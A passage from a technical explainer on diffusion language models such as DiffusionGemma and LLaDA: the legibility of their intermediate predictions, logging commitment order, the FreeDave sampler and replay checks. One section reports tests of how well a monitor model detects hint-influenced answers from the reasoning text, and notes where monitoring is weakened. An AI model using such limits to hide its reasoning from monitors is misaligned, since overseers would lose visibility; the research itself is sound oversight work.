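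A low depth doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is easy to follow. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even LLaDA-style models reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, because so much of the text can change at once.

### What the intermediate predictions show

Engels and colleagues examined individual responses pass by pass to study algorithmic transparency. Several of their examples involve non-chronological reasoning, in which later parts of the text take shape before earlier ones. They asked DiffusionGemma to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. By step 4, its top prediction was 9. Over the next three steps, it worked out the square roots of the endpoints and changed the answer to 8. Nine would be correct if 400 counted. A record of the commitment order could show that the answer was committed late, but it would not include the earlier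 prediction of 9.

A commitment record makes it easier to see the order in which the model writes code. For a Python function about subarrays, DiffusionGemma first produced the function name and code delimiters, then the main loop, and finally the variables and comments that appear earlier in the function. The record would show this sequence except where the model accepted several parts in the same pass.

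The model also estimates the length of its response very early. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, after one pass it predicted padding with near certainty beyond position 55, and the finished response had 50 tokens. Adding up the probability that each position is not padding gives an expected length, which closely tracked the real length as the number of requested sentences increased. A commitment record reflects this estimate only roughly, and only if it includes the padding.

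The commitment record shows only the final version of the text, so it doesn't capture smearing. Engels and colleagues use "token smearing" to mean uncertainty about a token's position. In a function that checks for balanced brackets, for example, "bracket" was a candidate across much of the description before it settled in its final places. In sequence smearing, whole alternatives overlap. Before DiffusionGemma arrived at 9 in the squares problem, its predictions were a roughly equal mixture of a response with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, with the words after the two-digit answer shifted by one position.

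An intermediate token can also disappear. Engels and colleagues asked for a Fibonacci-like sequence in which the word "Gold" replaces a final digit 3. The network often predicted the 3 first, continued the sequence, and then replaced the digit with "Gold". They call the 3 causally necessary for the later terms, but they inferred this from watching the predictions. Unlike the follow-up study with the palindrome, they don't report removing the token. A record of positions and passes would omit the 3, even if it marked the position as reopened.

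These are selected examples, and nobody has measured how often each behavior occurs. In their summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than autoregressive models.

The follow-up study replaced parts of the reasoning with random tokens and measured how often the answer changed. Answers that changed more often also tended to take longer to stop changing in normal runs. The timing of an answer is therefore some evidence of whether the model uses its written reasoning. But answers to harder problems both took longer to stop changing and were more sensitive to the replacement, so difficulty may explain part of the connection.

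### How much a monitor can learn from the finished text

Engels and colleagues also tested how well another model can monitor DiffusionGemma by reading its reasoning and final response. In one test, they added a hint to a science question and checked whether the answer changed. The monitor then had to detect the hint's influence from the text. In other tests, they checked whether the text mentioned a theorem that any correct solution needs.

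The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores, but only six of the twelve tests allowed a comparison. In five of the others, at least one model didn't react enough to the change in its prompt, and in the remaining one, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

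The responses also spanned many canvases. DiffusionGemma finishes one canvas before starting the next, so its long responses are partly autoregressive. The tests therefore don't show how well a monitor would work when all the reasoning happens inside one canvas. DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter than Gemma 4's on every test, which should have made monitoring harder.

### Drafts that the slower sampler would have written

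Another approach makes the fast sampler follow a checkable order. *Free Draft-and-Verification* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) presents FreeDave, which commits several tokens at once only if a sampler that commits one token per pass would have chosen the same tokens in the same order. It works with existing models such as LLaDA and needs no training.

1. FreeDave ranks the blanks by confidence and prepares several drafts. The first fills the top blank, the second fills the top two, and so on.
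2. The network processes all the drafts in parallel in the next forward pass.
3. For each draft, FreeDave finds the token that the slow sampler would commit next. If the result equals the following draft, that draft is verified.
4. It keeps the longest draft in the unbroken chain of matches. The network has already made predictions for that canvas, so FreeDave can use them to prepare new drafts.

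In the multiplication example from the first section, the equals sign had the highest confidence, followed by "12" and "4". With three drafts, the check could go like this:

| Draft | Slow sampler's next token | Token added in the next draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "=" | "12" | "12" | match |
| "=", "12" | "×" | "4" | mismatch |
| "=", "12", "4" | not checked | none | discarded |

FreeDave keeps the second draft and discards the third, even though "4" belongs in the finished text, because the slow sampler would have written "×" first. If the log includes the order of the drafts, it shows that "=" came before "12", although FreeDave accepted both after the same check. Recording this order removes ties without a separate run of the slow sampler. But the recovered order is the slow sampler's, so it still reflects any delay between when a prediction settles and when the slow sampler commits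 it.

### How far "lossless" holds

Wu and Zhang prove that FreeDave produces exactly the same text as the slow sampler. The first draft is always correct because it is the slow sampler's own next step, and each match extends the guarantee by one token. The proof assumes that the network gives the same predictions for a canvas whether it processes the canvas alone or alongside others.

Real hardware doesn't quite satisfy this. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and graphics cards may add them in a different order when the number of drafts changes, which can change the rounding. If two tokens have nearly equal confidence, that can change which one comes first. The two runs then have different canvases and may diverge further.

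To separate the algorithm's effects from those of rounding errors, Wu and Zhang used more precise 32-bit numbers and ran each draft separately. The texts then matched exactly on all 500 MATH-500 problems and all 164 HumanEval problems, for each of four models. This confirms that the algorithm works as proved, but running the drafts separately gives up the parallel processing that makes FreeDave fast.

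In normal operation, FreeDave's accuracy differed from the slow sampler's by up to 1.6 points on the mathematics and code benchmarks and by 2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wu and Zhang don't report how often the texts matched in these runs, and accuracy can't show it, because two responses can differ in wording and order but give the same answer. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same limitation for a different draft-and-verify method, whose text matches ordinary greedy decoding except at near-ties between predictions computed in different ways.

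The table shows the cost of checking, with LLaDA on GSM8K and a cache in every run. The threshold was 0.95.

| Sampler | Accuracy | Tokens per pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per pass | 78.8% | 1.00 | 34.2 |
| FreeDave | 78.6% | 2.50 | 68.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 78.9% | 2.61 | 77.5 |
| FreeDave with threshold | 78.1% | 4.39 | 105.9 |

FreeDave ran twice as fast as the slow sampler but 12% slower than the threshold rule. Each of its passes takes longer because the network processes up to four drafts. The extra memory was small at this setting, about 30 megabytes in a test with Dream, but it grows with the number and length of the drafts.

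The threshold version is faster, but it doesn't preserve the one-token order. Its drafts only have to match what the threshold rule would commit next, which may be several tokens at once. It also repeats that rule's mistakes. On MBPP with TraDo-4B, a smaller diffusion model, accuracy was 60.4% with one token per pass, 56.0% with the threshold and 57.2% with FreeDave added to the threshold.

Whether a method is "lossless" also depends on which slow sampler it is compared with. The reference sampler in these tests uses an approximate cache, so matching it doesn't mean matching LLaDA without a cache. *Structuring The Future* (2025) also proves that its draft method preserves the model's output distribution, but notes that exact checking can require a lot of computation in some settings. It requires less with certain caches or with models that can't attend to later blocks.

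### A fuller log

For ordinary samplers, a researcher can keep the commitment record and add the information that it lacks. A practical log could store one row for each position in each pass:

| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Token on the canvas before the pass | 4 | Shows replaced tokens and random refills |
| Eight most probable tokens, with probabilities | 64 | Shows confidence, settling times and rival candidates |
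| Entropy | 4 | Shows how much of an entropy budget the position uses |
| Flags for eligible, fallback, committed and undone | 1 | Shows what the sampler did and what it was allowed to do |

A position is eligible if the sampler was allowed to commit it in that pass. Without this flag, a reader can't tell whether the sampler rejected a token or its block had not yet opened. The positions flagged as committed in a pass make up its batch, so the log needs no separate batch field. The undone flag matters for DiffusionGemma, where Asaria and colleagues counted thousands of reversals, and for add-ons such as WINO.

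A canvas of 256 positions recorded over 17 passes gives 4,352 rows. At 73 bytes each, the log takes about 318 kilobytes before compression, compared with 256 bytes for a plain list of commitment passes. Storing the probability of every token would take about 2.3 gigabytes with DiffusionGemma's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and two bytes per probability. Storing only the eight leading tokens is a reasonable compromise, since DiffusionGemma performed normally when its vectors distinguished only those.

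The log is harder to read than to store because it contains 34,816 candidate tokens for a response of at most 256 tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that giving intermediate predictions to a monitor would make its prompts much longer and more expensive. A monitor could instead read only the rows where the top prediction changed or where a strong candidate never appeared in the finished text.

For LLaDA without a cache, a researcher could reconstruct most of this log afterwards. They could rebuild all 17 canvases from the finished text and the commitment record, then run one forward pass on each to recover the predictions, apart from rounding differences. The sampler's settings then determine which positions were eligible and which commitments were fallbacks. DiffusionGemma's log can't be reconstructed from the commitment record alone because of the model's random refills and vectors.

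### Why a slow replay can't certify the fast run

A replay runs the same model on the same prompt but commits one token per pass. This gives every token its own place in the order and shows whether the fast sampler's batches changed the text. A full canvas of 256 positions takes 256 passes instead of 17, so replay is more practical for a sample of responses than for all of them.

The two runs can diverge at the first batch. In the poker example, a fast sampler that commits the top prediction for both words writes "high pair". The replay commits "pair" first, because that prediction has higher confidence, and the network then predicts "one" or "two" for the remaining blank. The replay never writes "high", so it can't show whether "high" or "pair" came first in the fast run.

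Identical texts don't prove that the two runs followed the same path. A replay that commits "12" and then "4" shows that the model can produce the text in that order. But if the fast run committed both together, it had no order between them for the replay to confirm. FreeDave avoids this problem because it checks each draft before accepting it, and a mismatch changes what the fast run writes.

A more closely matched replay starts from each canvas of the fast run and fills only the next batch, one token at a time. An early difference then can't affect later comparisons, and the replay shows which batches changed because their tokens were committed together. Kasa and colleagues used this check on LLaDA and found that about 4% of batches changed under the factor rule. A full canvas with 17 batches takes 239 additional passes, because the fast run already contains the prediction for the first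 token in each batch.

DiffusionGemma has no simple equivalent. Because of the random refills, almost the whole canvas would stay random if its sampler accepted only one token per pass. A researcher would have to freeze accepted tokens, which changes how the model works. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model can also write autoregressively, but a replay in that mode would show only the left-to-right order that the mode imposes.
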